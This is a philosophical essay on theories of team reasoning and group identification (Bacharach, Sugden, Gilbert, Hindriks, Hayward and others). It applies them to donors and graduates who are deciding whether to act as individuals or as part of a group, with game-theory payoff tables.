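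Bacharach compares the Prisoner's Dilemma to the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. A player who compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection sees two people with a common interest. If she looks instead at the outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects, she sees two opponents. This would explain why some people find it obvious that a rational player cooperates and others find it just as obvious that she defects. He thinks both groups are right, just as those who see a duck and those who see a rabbit are both right.

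The comparison suggests that a person has one frame or the other, and Bacharach mostly assumes this in his book. Gold notes that Bacharach allowed both frames to come to mind at once in a 1997 paper. The economist Alessandra Smerilli later extended the theory so that a player who worries about a double-cross weighs the recommendations of team reasoning and individual reasoning against each other. That seems closer to how a hesitant donor thinks, but it gives up the idea that the frame determines her decision.

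Bacharach also distinguished a cue's salience, or how much it stands out, from its effectiveness, or how strongly it promotes or inhibits identification once a person has noticed it. Two laboratories might both be safer if they shared their test results, but few of their researchers will notice this if it emerges only from a technical appendix. An old quarrel between the directors would be far more salient. Bacharach speculated that more salient cues also tend to be more effective. In the process that follows, which he called affiliation, a person thinking about a group with some shared property comes to think of it as "us".

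Bacharach's theory sums up the result in a single number, ω, the probability that a given member identifies with the group and reasons as part of it. Through most of the book he assumes that anyone who identifies will go on to team reason. A footnote, which Gold quotes, drops this assumption. If a person identifies with probability v, and identification leads to team reasoning with probability p, then

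ω = pv.

Suppose that 80 per cent of donors identify with the group but only three quarters of those reason as part of it. Then ω is 0.75 × 0.8, or 60 per cent. Bacharach did not develop this point, but it matters to anyone estimating ω from a questionnaire. Even a perfect measure of how many people identify would give v, which is only an upper limit on ω.

### Sugden and confidence in the others

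Sugden also describes identification as a matter of framing. The individual sees her problem as "What should we do?" and so counts the group's objective among her reasons. But he adds that to see herself as a member of a team, she needs "some confidence that the other members of that team construe themselves as members too".

Suppose Player 1 sees that it would be best if both players cooperated, and thinks this bears on what she should do, but has no idea how Player 2 sees the game. On Bacharach's theory, she may still identify with the pair and take her uncertainty about Player 2 into account when she works out the best plan. On Sugden's theory, she does not yet identify with the pair. Gold's second step therefore has two parts for Sugden, and a person can complete one without the other.

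This condition seems to keep anyone from identifying, because Player 1 must first be confident that Player 2 identifies, and Player 2 must first be confident that Player 1 does. Sugden answers that the confidence can come from outside the decision at hand, through public acts of commitment or long experience of how people in a population behave. Two donors who have jointly funded ten projects, for example, have experience of this kind. Sugden's later formal version, as Gold and Sugden set it out, treats a person's own identification and her reason to believe that others identify as separate premises, so it is less clear there that the first depends on the second.

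A person who is certain that everyone else will do their part must still choose whether to endorse team reasoning, and she may prefer to decide as an individual. Another person may endorse team reasoning but find nobody to practise it with.

Sugden and Bacharach also disagree about what a person commits to when she identifies with a group. For Bacharach, she adopts the group's goal as her own and tries to do what is best for the group, even when some members don't join in. For Sugden, she is ready to do her part in joint action towards the goal, but needn't want to pursue it if the others won't do theirs. If all but one of the donors to a pandemic fund stop giving, Bacharach's account implies that the remaining donor still wants what is best for the group, and she may well carry on if her gift would still do some good. On Sugden's account, identifying with the other donors gives her no reason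 to continue, though she may have other reasons.

### Gilbert and open commitment

Gilbert calls a group a "plural subject" when its members have formed it by openly expressing their commitment. She focuses more on the attitudes that groups hold than on what they do, but Gold and Sugden suggest that her analysis could also explain how teams form. They see hints of a similar view in Martin Hollis, who reads Rousseau's social contract as a collective act of commitment that turns individuals into a group agent.

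Membership of a plural subject brings obligations. Gilbert means this as a conceptual point, not a moral claim, because committing oneself to something means putting oneself under an obligation to act on it. A member therefore does her part because she has committed herself to it, whether or not the plan is the best means to some objective. Provided that members keep their commitments, the people who belong to the group are also the people who identify with it. The drawback is that scattered contributors, such as a donor in one country and a researcher in another, don't form a plural subject if they have never expressed any commitment to each other, however similar their thoughts are.

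Gilbert and Bacharach may be closer than this suggests. In notes for a chapter he did not live to write, Bacharach imagined people suddenly seeing that they could write a paper together, take a pleasant walk round the garden or "bring down the appalling government together". Thinking of a joint action can make people think of its outcome, and vice versa, so a whole frame may come to mind at once. One person may then say something like "Would you like to dance?" For Gilbert, the question is the first stage in an agreement that makes the two of them a plural subject. For Bacharach, it is a way to change how the other person sees the situation. He thinks a person can deliberately influence someone else's frame, although she cannot choose her own.

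Bacharach's and Gilbert's accounts still disagree about an invitation that nobody answers. A reader may see an appeal that begins "Together we can prevent the next pandemic" and start to think about what "we" should do. On Bacharach's account she may already identify with the other readers, whereas Gilbert holds that she hasn't joined a group until she and others have expressed their commitment.

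### Hindriks on social categories

Hindriks (2012), in *Team reasoning and group identification*, argues that theorists of team reasoning have paid too little attention to social psychology. He accepts their basic idea that identifying with a group changes both who a person takes to be choosing and what she is trying to achieve, and he thinks the psychological evidence is consistent with it. But that evidence also indicates that identification depends more on how people sort themselves and others into social categories than these theorists recognise.

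This leads Hindriks to reject Bacharach's explanation, which he describes as the view that people identify with a group when they perceive a conflict between individual and collective interests. Hindriks replies that they do so when a social category is salient. Two people would come to think as "we" because they notice that both are nurses or both Norwegian, not because of the structure of the payoffs. He also wants to revise Sugden's account of trust, which derives trust from evidence about how people behave. Hindriks thinks trust comes from people's common knowledge that they belong to the same group.

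Bacharach had died by then, but his theory allows a partial reply. A perceived conflict of interests describes the Prisoner's Dilemma reasonably well but describes Hi-Lo poorly, since the players' interests coincide there and Bacharach expects identification to be most reliable. Social categories could also count as a kind of cue in his theory, because affiliation begins with a person thinking about a group that has some shared property. But a category can be salient without suggesting any joint action. Left-handed people may all notice that the scissors in an office are for right-handers and still not think of doing anything together. The most plausible view is that both kinds of cue matter, and that a person identifies most readily with a group that has both a name and something to gain by acting together. Colman and Gold (2017) similarly suggest building team reasoning into psychological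 theories of group identification.

If Hindriks is right about trust, scattered contributors are better placed than Sugden's theory implies. Two researchers who meet for the first time at a conference on AI safety have no experience of each other's behaviour, but each can see from the other's badge that they belong to the same field, and each knows that the other can see this. It is much less certain that a shared field is enough to make one rely on the other.

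### Signs that someone identifies

Nobody can directly observe whether a person thinks of a group as a single agent that includes her. Her own account may be unreliable, since Gold reports Bacharach's view that people often can't identify the principles behind their own conclusions, even when those principles are sound. Her behavior is also ambiguous, because members who identify with a group tend to like one another more and to expect more cooperation, and either of these could lead someone to cooperate without team reasoning.

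Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022), in *Testing team reasoning*, measured group identity with the "Inclusion of Other in Self" scale, on which people choose from pairs of circles that overlap to different degrees. This records how close a person feels to others, so it is better evidence of identification in the psychologists' sense than of a shared unit of agency. The different accounts point to more specific signs in a contributor's conduct:

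- She works out what the group should do before considering her own part, and talks about the decision as "ours". Bacharach, Sugden and Gilbert could all count this in favour of identification, though Bacharach would put less weight on her own explanation of her reasoning.
- She takes on a task that is useful only if others do theirs, such as paying for the data that several other teams would need to analyse. This too fits all three accounts, but an altruist who simply expected the other teams to do their work would act in the same way.
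- She does her part for as long as the others do theirs, and stops when she learns that they have stopped. This fits Sugden's account best. Bacharach would expect her to stop only if carrying on no longer served the group's goal.
- She and the others have told one another that they are committed, and she regards backing out as breaking an obligation. For Gilbert, this exchange is what forms the group. Sugden would treat it as a ground for confidence, and Bacharach as something that may bring "we" to mind.
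- She becomes readier to act with other people when something reminds her of a category they share. Hindriks would expect this even if the reminder tells her nothing new about what they could gain or how they have behaved.

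## Whether anyone has a reason to identify with a group

A contributor who shows none of these signs may wonder whether she ought to identify with the group. Suppose Shivani understands team reasoning, knows that many other people give to AI safety, and agrees that it would be best if they all did, but still regards her $10,000 as a private matter. Team reasoning gives her no reason to think otherwise, because it only covers what is rational for someone who already identifies with a group. Gold and Colman argue only that if a player identifies with her group, it is rational for her to do her part in its best plan (*Team reasoning and the rational choice of payoff-dominant outcomes in games*).

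Explaining how people come to identify with a group doesn't give them a reason to do so. A leaflet with photographs of other donors might get Shivani to think in terms of "we", and Bacharach or Hindriks could suggest why it worked. But a cult could recruit her with the same kind of leaflet, whether or not she had a reason to join.

### Bacharach and Sugden on the missing standpoint

Bacharach and Sugden both think Shivani can't decide whether to think as "we" or as "I" by asking which would serve her ends better. That would be instrumental reasoning, which takes a person's ends as given and looks for the best means to them. On their view, ends always belong to some agent, and she hasn't yet decided who the agent is.

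In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Player 1 can't say whether it is better to think as an individual or as a team until she chooses whose payoff to go by, and that choice already settles whether she or the pair is the agent. Thinking as a team looks like a mistake if she goes by her own payoff, because it leads her to cooperate when she would get 1 more by defecting, whatever Player 2 does. But thinking as an individual leads both players to defect, which looks like a mistake if she goes by the pair's average payoff.

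Gold explains that, for Bacharach, a person always evaluates outcomes from inside either the "I" frame or the "we" frame, so she can never compare the two from outside. Sugden does let people choose. He regards individual and team reasoning as two modes that a person might endorse, but he recognises no neutral idea of rationality, or even of valid reasoning, that would rank one above the other. People may choose to reason as a team where everyone stands to gain, but rationality doesn't require it, so Shivani would make no error by continuing to think as "I".

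### Hurley on choosing the unit of agency

The philosopher Susan Hurley thought that a theory of rational choice should say which of the possible units of agency a person should act in. In *The limits of individualism are not the limits of rationality*, Hurley (2003) argued that people can evaluate actions by their consequences without always taking the individual as the unit. Units can overlap. A researcher may act for herself, as part of her laboratory or as part of her whole field, so she faces the question of which unit to act in. Hurley found it hard to justify always answering "the individual", and thought that acting as part of a group is natural and can be rational.

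In a later chapter, *Rational Agency, Cooperation and Mind-reading*, Hurley described how changing the unit changes the background against which one works out the consequences of its activity. The background is whatever happens outside the unit. The research centre, for example, needs gifts from all of 100 donors. If the unit is a single donor, she has to estimate how likely the other 99 gifts are, because they belong to the background, as does the price of land. If the unit is all 100 donors, every gift is part of the action, and the background contains only things that none of them decides.

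According to Gold, Hurley thinks a person should choose the unit of agency that best achieves her own goals, which depend on what she wants and on her ethical views. An individual can see that a group she belongs to could bring about outcomes she prefers to any she could bring about alone. Gold identifies two readings of this view and thinks both have problems.

Hurley may mean that the individual's own goals provide the standard. Gold objects that once we accept agents at several levels, it isn't clear why the individual's goals should take priority over the group's when we evaluate outcomes. A natural reply is that individuals make the choices. Gold and Colman answer that, strictly speaking, they don't. Decision theorists often model a person as a series of "timeslices", or selves at a moment, whose preferences may conflict. A driver who decides each morning whether to wear a seatbelt is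 a different timeslice every day, and today's timeslice might prefer not to bother. If making the choice were enough to give an agent's goals priority, today's preference would override the driver's interests over her whole life, but most people think the reverse. The comparison undermines this defence of the individual's priority, but it doesn't rule out a better one.

On Gold's other reading, the standard comes from morality. A utilitarian evaluates outcomes by everyone's welfare, whether she acts alone or in a group. She could decide which team to join by asking where her membership would do the most good, much as Regan proposed in a 1980 theory of cooperation among utilitarians. Gold and Colman accept that this works for people who already have moral ends, but object that it doesn't explain why a rational person should adopt such ends, which philosophers have been trying to explain since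 Plato's *Republic*. They also cite Nicholas Bardsley's point that someone who wonders "should I ask what I am to do, or what we are to do?" is already asking as an individual.

### Anderson, Gauthier and the moral route

Two other philosophers think rationality favours something like identification, but both admit they haven't shown it. Elizabeth Anderson (2001), in *Unstrapping the straitjacket of ‘preference’*, discusses how a person's many identities may make conflicting demands on her. According to Gold, Anderson holds that morality requires people to reconcile these demands by identifying with a community that includes them all, Kant's Kingdom of Ends, an ideal community in which everyone lives by laws that all could make for themselves. If Anderson is right, Shivani should start from the widest possible "we" rather than from the donors to one cause. But Anderson says she has no argument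 that rationality requires this, and only hopes that someone will discover principles of rational identification.

David Gauthier has argued since the 1980s that cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma can be instrumentally rational. In a 2013 version of his theory, he contrasts maximising one's own payoff with Pareto-optimisation. Under Pareto-optimisation, all the players receive a single set of instructions, and each player's instruction assumes that the others accept theirs. The result must be efficient and divide the gains fairly. Gold and Colman regard this as team reasoning under another name. Gauthier defends Pareto-optimisation by saying that people could accept it as part of a society that benefits all its members. That is a reason to call it a good social morality, but he concedes that he hasn't yet connected social morality with rational choice.

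Gold and Colman doubt that anyone will find the missing connection. They conclude that showing that people ought to identify with a group takes more than instrumental rationality, which provides no way to judge ends. They think the best place to look is in an account of what makes a life worthwhile and why long projects matter in it. Christine Korsgaard, for example, argues that because it is rational to pursue projects over time, a person should put her whole life ahead of her present moment. Parfit instead ties rationality to the present self, but he reaches a similar conclusion by holding that morality may require that self to do what is best for the person, or for the group.

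These routes turn team reasoning from a theory of rational choice into a theory of moral choice, which many of its proponents don't want. Economists who hope to explain why strangers choose high in Hi-Lo have good reason to object. The change is only a small drawback for someone who gives money to prevent human extinction, since she probably decided to give on moral grounds.

### Browne's case that identifying is unnecessary

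Katharine Browne's *Why Should We Team Reason?* (2018) raises a different objection, which applies even to people with moral ends. Browne examines Hurley's attempt to show that joining a team is rational, and argues that nobody needs to join one to get the benefits of coordination or cooperation. In her view, people will often do better by reasoning as individuals. She also sees a general problem for the theory, because the conditions that make it rational for a team member to use team reasoning make joining the team unnecessary.

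Suppose that in Hi-Lo, Player 1 has assurance that Player 2 identifies with the pair and will choose high. On Sugden's theory she may then reason as part of the team, which leads her to choose high. But she would choose high anyway, because it gets her 2 and low gets her nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same assurance makes individual reasoning more profitable, since she gets 4 by defecting against a cooperator and only 3 by cooperating. Players who care only about the average payoff aren't tempted to defect, but they don't need to identify with the pair to cooperate either. If one is sure that the other will cooperate, the average is 3 if she cooperates and 2 if she defects.

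This argument is strong when applied to a single person who is confident of the others, but weaker when applied to everyone. If Player 1 is confident only because she knows that Player 2 reasons as a team member, her individual reasoning relies on someone else's team reasoning. If Player 2 relies on Player 1 in the same way, neither has any basis for confidence. An established custom of choosing high would remove the problem, because the players could then predict each other from past behaviour. Without such a custom, Browne's argument shows that one player could leave the team reasoning to the other, but not that both could.

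### Hayward's Altruist's Dilemma

*Doing our 'best'?* (Hayward, 2024) describes a group of people who each try to do the most good they can. The main character, Henry, wants more than anything to make the world better. He leaves university believing that politics is the way to do this, and on the best evidence he can find, certain reforms on climate change, health care, education and foreign aid would clearly benefit people. He asks an organisation called Doing the Best We Can for advice. Its staff agree that the reforms would be immensely valuable, but point out that a campaign needs many people and that not enough are likely to join. They tell him he would do more good by taking a well-paid job and giving to effective charities, and he reluctantly agrees.

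Then Henry notices that many of his fellow students went to the same organisation and got the same advice. They are as able and committed as he is, and would have gone into politics if they had thought it was the rational way to do good. By persuading them all that too few people would campaign, the organisation helped to make this true. The chance that a campaign for reform succeeds depends almost entirely on how many people are willing to try, unlike research on nuclear fusion, which may fail however many people work on it. If Henry and his peers had all gone into politics, they would probably have achieved more than they did with their donations.

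Suppose, for illustration, that the reform is worth 100 and needs all ten graduates to campaign for it, while a career of charitable giving is worth 1. Together they achieve 100 if they all campaign and 10 if they all give. If Henry thinks each of the other nine is 50 per cent likely to campaign, independently, the chance that all nine will is 1 in 512. Campaigning is then worth about 0.2 in expectation, less than the 1 from giving, so he should give to charity. He should campaign only if he thinks each of them is at least 60 per cent likely to do so.

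Henry's first thought is that the organisation should have misled its clients for the greater good, by telling them to campaign even though each had more reason to give. Hayward rejects this because under utilitarianism everyone has the same reasons. If it is best for the organisation to get Henry to campaign, then it is best for Henry to campaign, and he had most reason to do so before anyone advised him. Advice can create a reason when two options are equally good, as when friends could meet at either of two cafés and someone names one, but campaigning for reform and giving to charity are not equally good.

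Effective altruists have a simpler answer, which Hayward attributes to Berkey. If political reform does the most good, their principles already recommend it, and any mistake lies in how they applied them. Greaves's advice to look for whatever adds the most expected value, including joint projects, is similar. Hayward replies that this answer is circular for people who all follow such principles. Campaigning has the highest expected value only if enough of the others will campaign, they will campaign only if the principles recommend it, and the principles recommend it only if it has the highest expected value. Assigning everyone a 50 per cent chance of choosing each option removes the circularity but gives the wrong result, favouring high in Hi-Lo and charity in the Altruist's Dilemma.

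Hayward may be too quick to dismiss the organisation's power to help. Campaigning is stable once everyone expects it, so a public recommendation could raise each graduate's confidence that the others will campaign from 50 to 70 per cent, and so give each an ordinary individual reason to campaign. He can answer that a graduate would first need grounds to think the others will heed the recommendation, and that they are all waiting for the same grounds.

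### Two sets of reasons

Hayward's own solution starts from the idea that morality gives people whatever reasons it is best for them to follow. Utilitarians usually assume that these are reasons for each person to choose the best of her own options. In the Altruist's Dilemma, people who all follow such reasons end up with the worse outcome, so Hayward concludes that they also have team reasons. These are reasons for each person to play her part in the best outcome they can bring about together. He adapts the idea of team reasons from Bacharach, but uses it to say what people ought to do rather than how they think.

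But team reasons don't settle what Henry should do. They exist whether or not anyone acts on them, and if too few of his peers do, he will waste his career on a hopeless campaign. He might decide to follow team reasons only if he can predict that the others will, but if they all make the same decision, nobody starts campaigning. He might instead use team reasons to decide whether to follow team reasons, in which case he campaigns whatever the others do. The original problem therefore recurs when he decides whether to follow team reasons.

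Hayward accepts both sets of reasons as fundamental. Henry has reasons to campaign, because those are the reasons it is best for all the graduates to follow together. He also has reasons to give to charity, because those are the reasons it is best for him to follow, given a prediction that few others will join him. Hayward thinks "the reasons it is best to follow" can properly mean either set, and he doesn't rank them. His view explains why Henry feels torn but doesn't settle what Henry should do. Hayward considers one way out, found in David Hume, which is to stop asking which act is best and judge only whether a society's norms are useful.

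Hayward's preferred solution is to change society so that the two kinds of reasons agree. If Henry's peers reliably cooperate, he can predict that they will campaign, and campaigning is then also his own best option. Hayward thinks this takes organisation, a virtue of solidarity like that of the trade union movement, and sanctions against those who drop out after calculating that they could do more good elsewhere. He assumes that each campaigner still adds something. If the reform needed only eight of the ten graduates, and all ten were sure to campaign, an altruist could do more good by leaving to earn money for charity. The team's best plan would also have two of them leave, but it wouldn't determine which two.

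### Options a person does not control

The commenter who challenged Kosonen on the forum would tell Henry to ignore what all the graduates could do together. The commenter reasons as a consequentialist who cares only about welfare. Such a person compares the options she has by how likely each is to lead to each level of welfare. Shivani can give or not give, but she can't make anyone else give, so "we all give" isn't one of her options. Her comparison therefore leaves out the chance that all the donors together prevent a catastrophe. The commenter thinks she would need a reason that isn't about welfare to include it.

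The commenter isn't much troubled by the complaint that people who reason this way do worse as a group. Nobody can choose the procedures that everyone else follows, and someone who changed her own procedure to suit an imaginary world where everyone agreed would expect worse results in the real one, which seems self-defeating too. The commenter also mentions Joseph Mendola's 1986 argument that it is too strict to require a theory to do well whenever everyone follows it. Aliens might punish people so harshly for following their theory that their actions did more harm than good, and then even consequentialism would fail this requirement. The commenter isn't entirely convinced, however, and allows that it may count in a theory's favour if groups who follow it defeat themselves less often.

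Hayward and the commenter agree that only welfare ultimately matters, and that counting collective options is incompatible with act utilitarianism, the view that each person should do the best act open to her. They disagree about what a person may treat as fixed when she decides. The commenter thinks a person should treat other people's choices as facts about the world and predict them as well as she can. Hayward objects that this treats her own decision as open and everyone else's as a brute fact, though the others are deciding too and the same moral reasons apply to them. He argues that when several people are all trying to do what is best, there is often no settled fact beforehand about what the others will do.

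Hayward's objection is most convincing for a few people who think alike and know little else about one another. The ten graduates can hardly predict each other without first working out what they themselves should do. But the commenter needs only the claim that Henry's thinking doesn't control theirs, which is true. Good independent evidence, such as a record of how many people joined the last five campaigns, makes prediction possible, and Hayward agrees that Henry should respond to it.

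Unlike Henry, Shivani doesn't have to worry about a self-fulfilling prophecy if gifts add up in proportion, because the value of her gift then doesn't depend on what other donors do. If she ignores tiny probabilities, she could use Hayward's argument to avoid the asteroid operators' problem. But she would have to accept his premise that morality assigns reasons to people jointly, which the commenter rejects.

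An impartial aim removes part of the problem. Bacharach and Sugden's argument is strongest when outcomes rank differently for "I" and for "we", as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Shivani and the other donors want only what is best for everyone, she judges outcomes by the same standard whether she thinks as an individual or as part of the group. She also does not need to explain why a rational person should adopt moral ends, because she has already adopted them.

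The shared aim also makes Henry's trap easier to escape than an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, because if everyone else campaigns, he makes things worse by his own standard by not joining them. Larry Temkin has argued that people who each do the most good they can may still face an Each-We Dilemma. Clark and Pummer, in *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism*, reply that his argument depends on more controversial claims about impartiality and goodness than it first appears to. Henry can be trapped even if Temkin's stronger claim is false, as long as everyone giving to charity is stable as well as everyone campaigning.

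An impartial aim doesn't settle whether a person should choose as an individual or as a member of a group. If Henry has a reliable estimate of how many peers will campaign, he can use his aim to compare his own two options and has no need to think as "we". Without such an estimate, he can't work out what to do as an individual, but by thinking as "we" he can reach an answer that every graduate with the same aim could also reach. That is a reason of sorts to identify with the others, but acting on it is a gamble, because Henry's campaigning achieves nothing if even one of the nine decides to take the well-paid job.

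## Assurance that the others reason the same way

Sugden's version of team reasoning spares Henry that gamble, because it gives him no reason to campaign until he has assurance about the other nine. Sugden presented it in *The logic of team reasoning* (2003), and Gold and Sugden restate it as a schema they call mutually assured team reasoning. As in the basic schema, S is the group, U is the team objective and A is a plan that assigns an action to every member:

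1. I belong to S.
2. I identify with S, and I acknowledge that its objective is U.
3. The members of S have reciprocal reason to believe that each of them identifies with S and acknowledges U as its objective.
4. They have reciprocal reason to believe that each of them endorses mutually assured team reasoning and acts on it.
5. They have common reason to believe that A, and no other plan, makes U as high as possible.

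Conclusion: I should do my part of A.

For Henry, S is the ten graduates and A is the plan in which all ten campaign. He is one of them and can decide to identify with them. The basic schema required him to want to maximise U, but here he only has to acknowledge U as the group's objective, so he is free to stop if the others drop out. The premise about the best plan is easy to meet, since anyone who knows the figures can see that the reform is worth more than ten careers of charitable giving. The difficult requirement is what Henry has to believe about the other nine.

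The basic schema has no premise about how the others reason. If its validity is obvious to every rational person, members who know that the others are rational can count on them to use it. Sugden doesn't claim that the validity of team reasoning is obvious to every rational person, so Henry can't tell whether the others have adopted it just from knowing that they are rational.

If any premise fails, Henry can't conclude that he should campaign or that he should give to charity. He has to decide some other way, most likely as an individual.

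### What "reason to believe" requires

Sugden takes the idea of reason to believe from the philosopher David Lewis, whose theory of convention Sugden and Robin Cubitt reconstructed in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003). A person has reason to believe something if she can infer it from propositions she accepts as true, using rules of inference she accepts as valid. What she has reason to believe may be false, so reason to believe is weaker than the common knowledge in the basic schema. For example, Henry could have excellent reason to believe that all nine will campaign and then find that one of them has taken a job at a bank instead.

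The members of a group have common reason to believe something if each has reason to believe it, each has reason to believe that each of them does, and so on. Reciprocal reason to believe concerns a property that members may have, such as "will campaign". Suppose Rosa is one of the other graduates. Henry then has reason to believe that she will campaign, that she has reason to believe he will, and that she has reason to believe that he has reason to believe she will. The definition doesn't cover what members believe about themselves, so it doesn't require Henry to have reason to believe that he will campaign.

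Gold and Sugden leave out Henry's own choice because he is using the schema to decide whether to campaign. If he took it as a premise that he will campaign, he would be assuming the answer. Other people can still predict what he will do. If two players have always cooperated in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, Player 2 has good grounds to expect Player 1 to cooperate again. Player 1 can recognise this and still ask whether she should cooperate. The premise about endorsement also has to exclude Henry's own choice, because it covers acting on team reasoning as well as accepting it. The premise about the best plan doesn't, because it isn't about what anyone will choose.

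### A commitment that waits for others

The schema looks circular because one of its premises is that the members endorse the schema. Gold and Sugden reply by comparing it to an international treaty that comes into force only when a certain number of nations have ratified it. A nation that ratifies early makes a real commitment but has nothing to do until enough others have joined. Similarly, Henry can endorse mutually assured team reasoning on his own, and his commitment requires nothing of him until he has assurance about the others.

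The comparison shows that the requirement is coherent, but not that Henry will ever meet it. Governments can find out which others have ratified a treaty, but nobody keeps a list of graduates who have endorsed team reasoning. All ten could therefore have endorsed it without any of them having reason to act.

The treaty is also less demanding than the schema, because it takes effect once enough nations ratify it and binds only those that do, while the schema requires assurance about every member. Sugden's (2014) *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit* uses a closer comparison, a contract that takes effect once both parties have signed.

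Gold (2014) notes in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* that a person can have either endorsement or assurance without the other. Suppose ten researchers in a laboratory have checked one another's results for years. Lena, one of the ten, is sure that the other nine will continue and that they think of it as something they all do together. But when a colleague's draft arrives, she asks only whether reading it would help her own career, so she has assurance without endorsing team reasoning. Tomás, who used to work there, endorses team reasoning because he still thinks of checking results as a shared task. He lacks assurance, however, because he has moved to an institute where he knows nobody. He might start checking drafts if he learned more about his new colleagues, whereas Lena already knows enough about hers to have assurance.

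Roth (2014), in *Team Reasoning and Shared Intention*, raises a problem like Browne's for the premise about endorsement. If Player 1 has evidence that Player 2 is a team reasoner, choosing high is already Player 1's best individual reply in Hi-Lo. Roth concludes that if team reasoning is a distinct way of reasoning, the belief that others use it can't rest on ordinary evidence and must be a presumption that comes with reasoning this way, which a person may hold until there is evidence against it.

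A presumption that others reason the same way would greatly help scattered contributors, because they have so little evidence about one another. It is plausible in Hi-Lo, where hardly anyone sees a reason to choose low, but much less so among donors, who know that many thoughtful people would rather pay for malaria nets.

Roth's problem is also less serious where interests conflict, as in the Trust Game, which Sugden analyses. Player A can hold, in which case both players get nothing, or send. If A sends, player B can return, so that both get 2, or keep, so that B gets 5 and A loses 1. Once A has sent, B knows what A has done, but B's best reply as an individual is to keep, so B still needs team reasoning, or some other motive, to return.

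Sugden considers a simpler rule that doesn't require B to know how A reasons: do your part of a mutually beneficial practice whenever you expect the others to do theirs. He calls this an intelligible moral principle. But B can already see what A has done, and could follow the rule without asking why A sent, so the rule doesn't explain how B could mean to repay A's trust. A donor who only wants to know whether to give may find the simpler rule good enough. The donor would have to forecast what others will do, which is hard but easier than finding out how they reason.

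### Where assurance can come from

Sugden's two sources of assurance, public commitment and experience of how people behave, support it in different ways. Suppose the ten graduates meet, and each declares to the rest that she will campaign if the others will. Lewis's theory explains how one event can support the endless series of beliefs about beliefs. Everyone at the meeting has reason to believe that the declarations took place, and that everyone else has reason to believe this too. The declarations also give everyone reason to believe that the speakers are committed. As long as they have reason to think they all draw inferences in the same way, each can work out what the others believe, what the others believe about her, and so on.

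If each graduate instead sent a private message to an organiser, the organiser would know that all ten were willing, but no graduate would know that the others were. The wording also matters, because a graduate who promises to campaign whatever happens shows what she will do, but not that she sees it as her part of a joint plan. On Gilbert's account the declaration would create an obligation, but *The logic of team reasoning* argues that people can have assurance even when nobody is obliged to reason as part of a team.

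People can gain assurance from experience, without holding a meeting. In Gold and Sugden's example, members of a population generally give directions when a stranger asks. Each member may take this custom as evidence that the others identify with the population, endorse team reasoning and see the custom as the best plan for everyone. A traveller can then rely on people she has never met, provided they belong to that population and her request is like earlier ones.

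Regular behaviour can have other explanations, however. Sugden compares the Trust Game with two variants, in which the choices are the same but the payoffs differ. (A's payoff comes first.)

| | A holds | A sends, B returns | A sends, B keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust Game** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | −1, 5 |
| **Market Game** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | −1, −1 |
| **Confidence Game** | 0, 0 | 2, −2 | −5, 0 |

In the Market Game, A might be a baker who hands over a loaf and B a customer who can pay or run away. The customer would lose more than she gained by running away, so she pays even if she cares only about herself. Sugden thinks that she and the baker may still see the sale as something they do together for mutual benefit. But the baker can't tell from the fact that people pay whether they see it that way or care only about themselves. In the Trust Game, B's payoff is 3 lower if she returns, so a population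 in which people regularly return provides better evidence that they endorse team reasoning.

The same problem affects evidence about donors. If a thousand people give to AI safety every year because each thinks her own gift has a high expected value, their record suggests they will keep giving. But it gives little reason to think they would fund a centre that needs every one of them, because they have never had to rely on one another. Better evidence would be a record of joint projects in which members did their share even when their money or time could have done more good elsewhere.

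Sugden's later schema makes more use of such records. It drops the requirement of a single best plan and applies to any practice that benefits everyone taking part, as long as the members have reciprocal reason to believe that each will follow it. Drivers can follow the local customs about who gives way, for example, even if traffic engineers could design better ones. The schema suits donors who already support an established fund and don't know whether it is the best use of their money. It is less useful to Henry, because his campaign doesn't exist yet and so there is no practice of joining it.

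### Mutual advantage or the good of the team

Bacharach's team reasoners don't need assurance. He and Sugden differ on this because they differ about what a team is for.

Sugden illustrates the disagreement with a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Column: cooperate | Column: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: cooperate** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Row: defect** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose U is the sum of the two payoffs, so U is 2 if both cooperate, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Row then adds 1 to U by cooperating, whatever Column does. On Bacharach's theory, if Row identifies with the pair, he should cooperate even if he is almost certain that Column will defect and leave him with −1.

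Bacharach accepted this kind of result. He left it to experiments to determine the exact form of U, but expected U to rise whenever some members gain and none lose, and to reflect principles of fairness. He didn't rule out objectives that make some members worse off. Gold reports that Bacharach thought group identification could explain why members of nationalist movements are ready to die for their cause.

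Sugden holds that people reason as a team to cooperate for mutual advantage, so team reasoning shouldn't leave anyone worse off in her own judgment. He distinguishes the common interests of the members from the collective interest of the team considered as a single entity. Row's sacrifice serves the collective interest, but Column does nothing in return. Sugden therefore requires assurance, so that when Row cooperates he is taking part in something that benefits him too.

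Other theorists also divide along these lines. As Gold points out, those who let a team add up its members' payoffs tend to be doing psychology, like Bacharach, or moral theory, like Regan. Critics can object to adding up payoffs as John Rawls objected to utilitarianism, on the grounds that it neglects the separateness of persons. Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater, who are closer to Sugden, suggest that people who think as "we" work out what they would agree to if they could bargain, then do it without bargaining.

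Sugden defines a mutually beneficial practice as one that gives every player more than her maximin payoff, which is the most she can guarantee herself whatever the others do. However the players are split into two groups, each group must also gain from the other's participation.

He shows why both conditions matter with an example of three drivers stuck in a snowdrift. Those who dig a way out lose 6 in total, split equally among them, and every driver gains 4 once the way is clear. If all three dig, each ends up with 2. If only two dig, they get 1 each and the third gets 4. Everyone is then better off than if they all stayed stuck, but the practice isn't mutually beneficial because the diggers gain nothing from the driver who waits.

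Roth gives another reason for wanting assurance, which doesn't depend on who benefits. A person can't sensibly intend to lift her end of a sofa that is too heavy for one person unless she has reason to think someone will lift the other end. Similarly, a donor can always send her money, but she can't sensibly intend to pay her share of opening a research centre unless she has reason to think it will open. This applies to altruists too, but only when each contribution is useless without the others, not when each gift does some good by itself.

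### Beneficiaries who cannot be members

Most of the people who would benefit from preventing human extinction have not been born. They can't identify with a group today, endorse a way of reasoning or do their part in a plan. *What Is Team Reasoning?*, a set of teaching notes from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, quotes Sugden's view that a team exists to the extent that its members take themselves to be members. On that view, future people don't belong to the team, and their gains can't make a practice count as mutually beneficial.

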